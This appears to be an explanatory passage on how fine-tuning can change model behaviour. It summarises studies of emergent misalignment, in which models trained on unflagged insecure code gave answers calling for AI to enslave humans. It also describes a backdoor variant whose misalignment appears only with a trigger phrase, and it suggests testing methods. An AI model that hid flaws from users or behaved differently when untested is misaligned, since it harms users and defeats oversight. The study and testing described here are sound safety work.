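Fine-tuning can make a model less trustworthy even when the model keeps its knowledge. After standard SFT on the invented authors, Qwen3-4B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 13.9 points. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. Prashant and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness. A wrong answer adds 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.25 at 50%. FINCH limited the loss on TruthfulQA to 2.6 points, but most of the increase in Brier score remained. Training on long mathematical solutions can also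 make a model more willing to help with harmful requests.

The best-known example of an unexpected change is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task alters a model's answers to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer whose code had a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The team then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, including some that called for AI to enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The team had picked the eight questions because they were interesting. The rate was about 6% on a broader set fixed in advance.

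In the control conditions, a model trained on secure code showed no such change, and neither did a model trained on the same flawed code when the user's request explained that it was for a computer security class. Flawed code alone therefore can't be the cause. The misaligned model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would hide a flaw from a user who hadn't asked for one. In another condition, the training data included flawed code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers only when that phrase was present, so a test without it would have missed them.

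The effect was weaker in the open models the team tried, and those models' answers were often incoherent. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced a much clearer effect with other data, such as bad medical advice. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, nearly all were coherent, and the effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. So the effect also occurs with data other than code and in models other than GPT-4o, but its size varies greatly with both.

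Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models narrow sets of harmful examples and then asked unrelated questions. With 64 examples, 2 to 17% of the answers were misaligned, and with 256 examples the rate reached 58% in the worst case. However, removing the examples returns the model to normal.

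The shop can test for such changes by asking both versions of its model the same open questions many times and having people or another model judge the answers. Some of the questions should resemble the training prompts in format, in case the change depends on that format. Finding rare behaviour takes a large sample. If none of 300 independent answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

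A fine-tuned model can generalise much further than anyone wanted, as the one trained on flawed code did. The shop could have a milder version of this problem. If it fine-tunes a model on replies that politely refuse late refunds, it will want the model to refuse late refunds for products that weren't in the training data, but not to refuse a customer whose kettle is under a safety recall. Both refusals would be generalisations from the same examples, so the test suite needs cases where the trained behaviour should carry over and cases where it should not.
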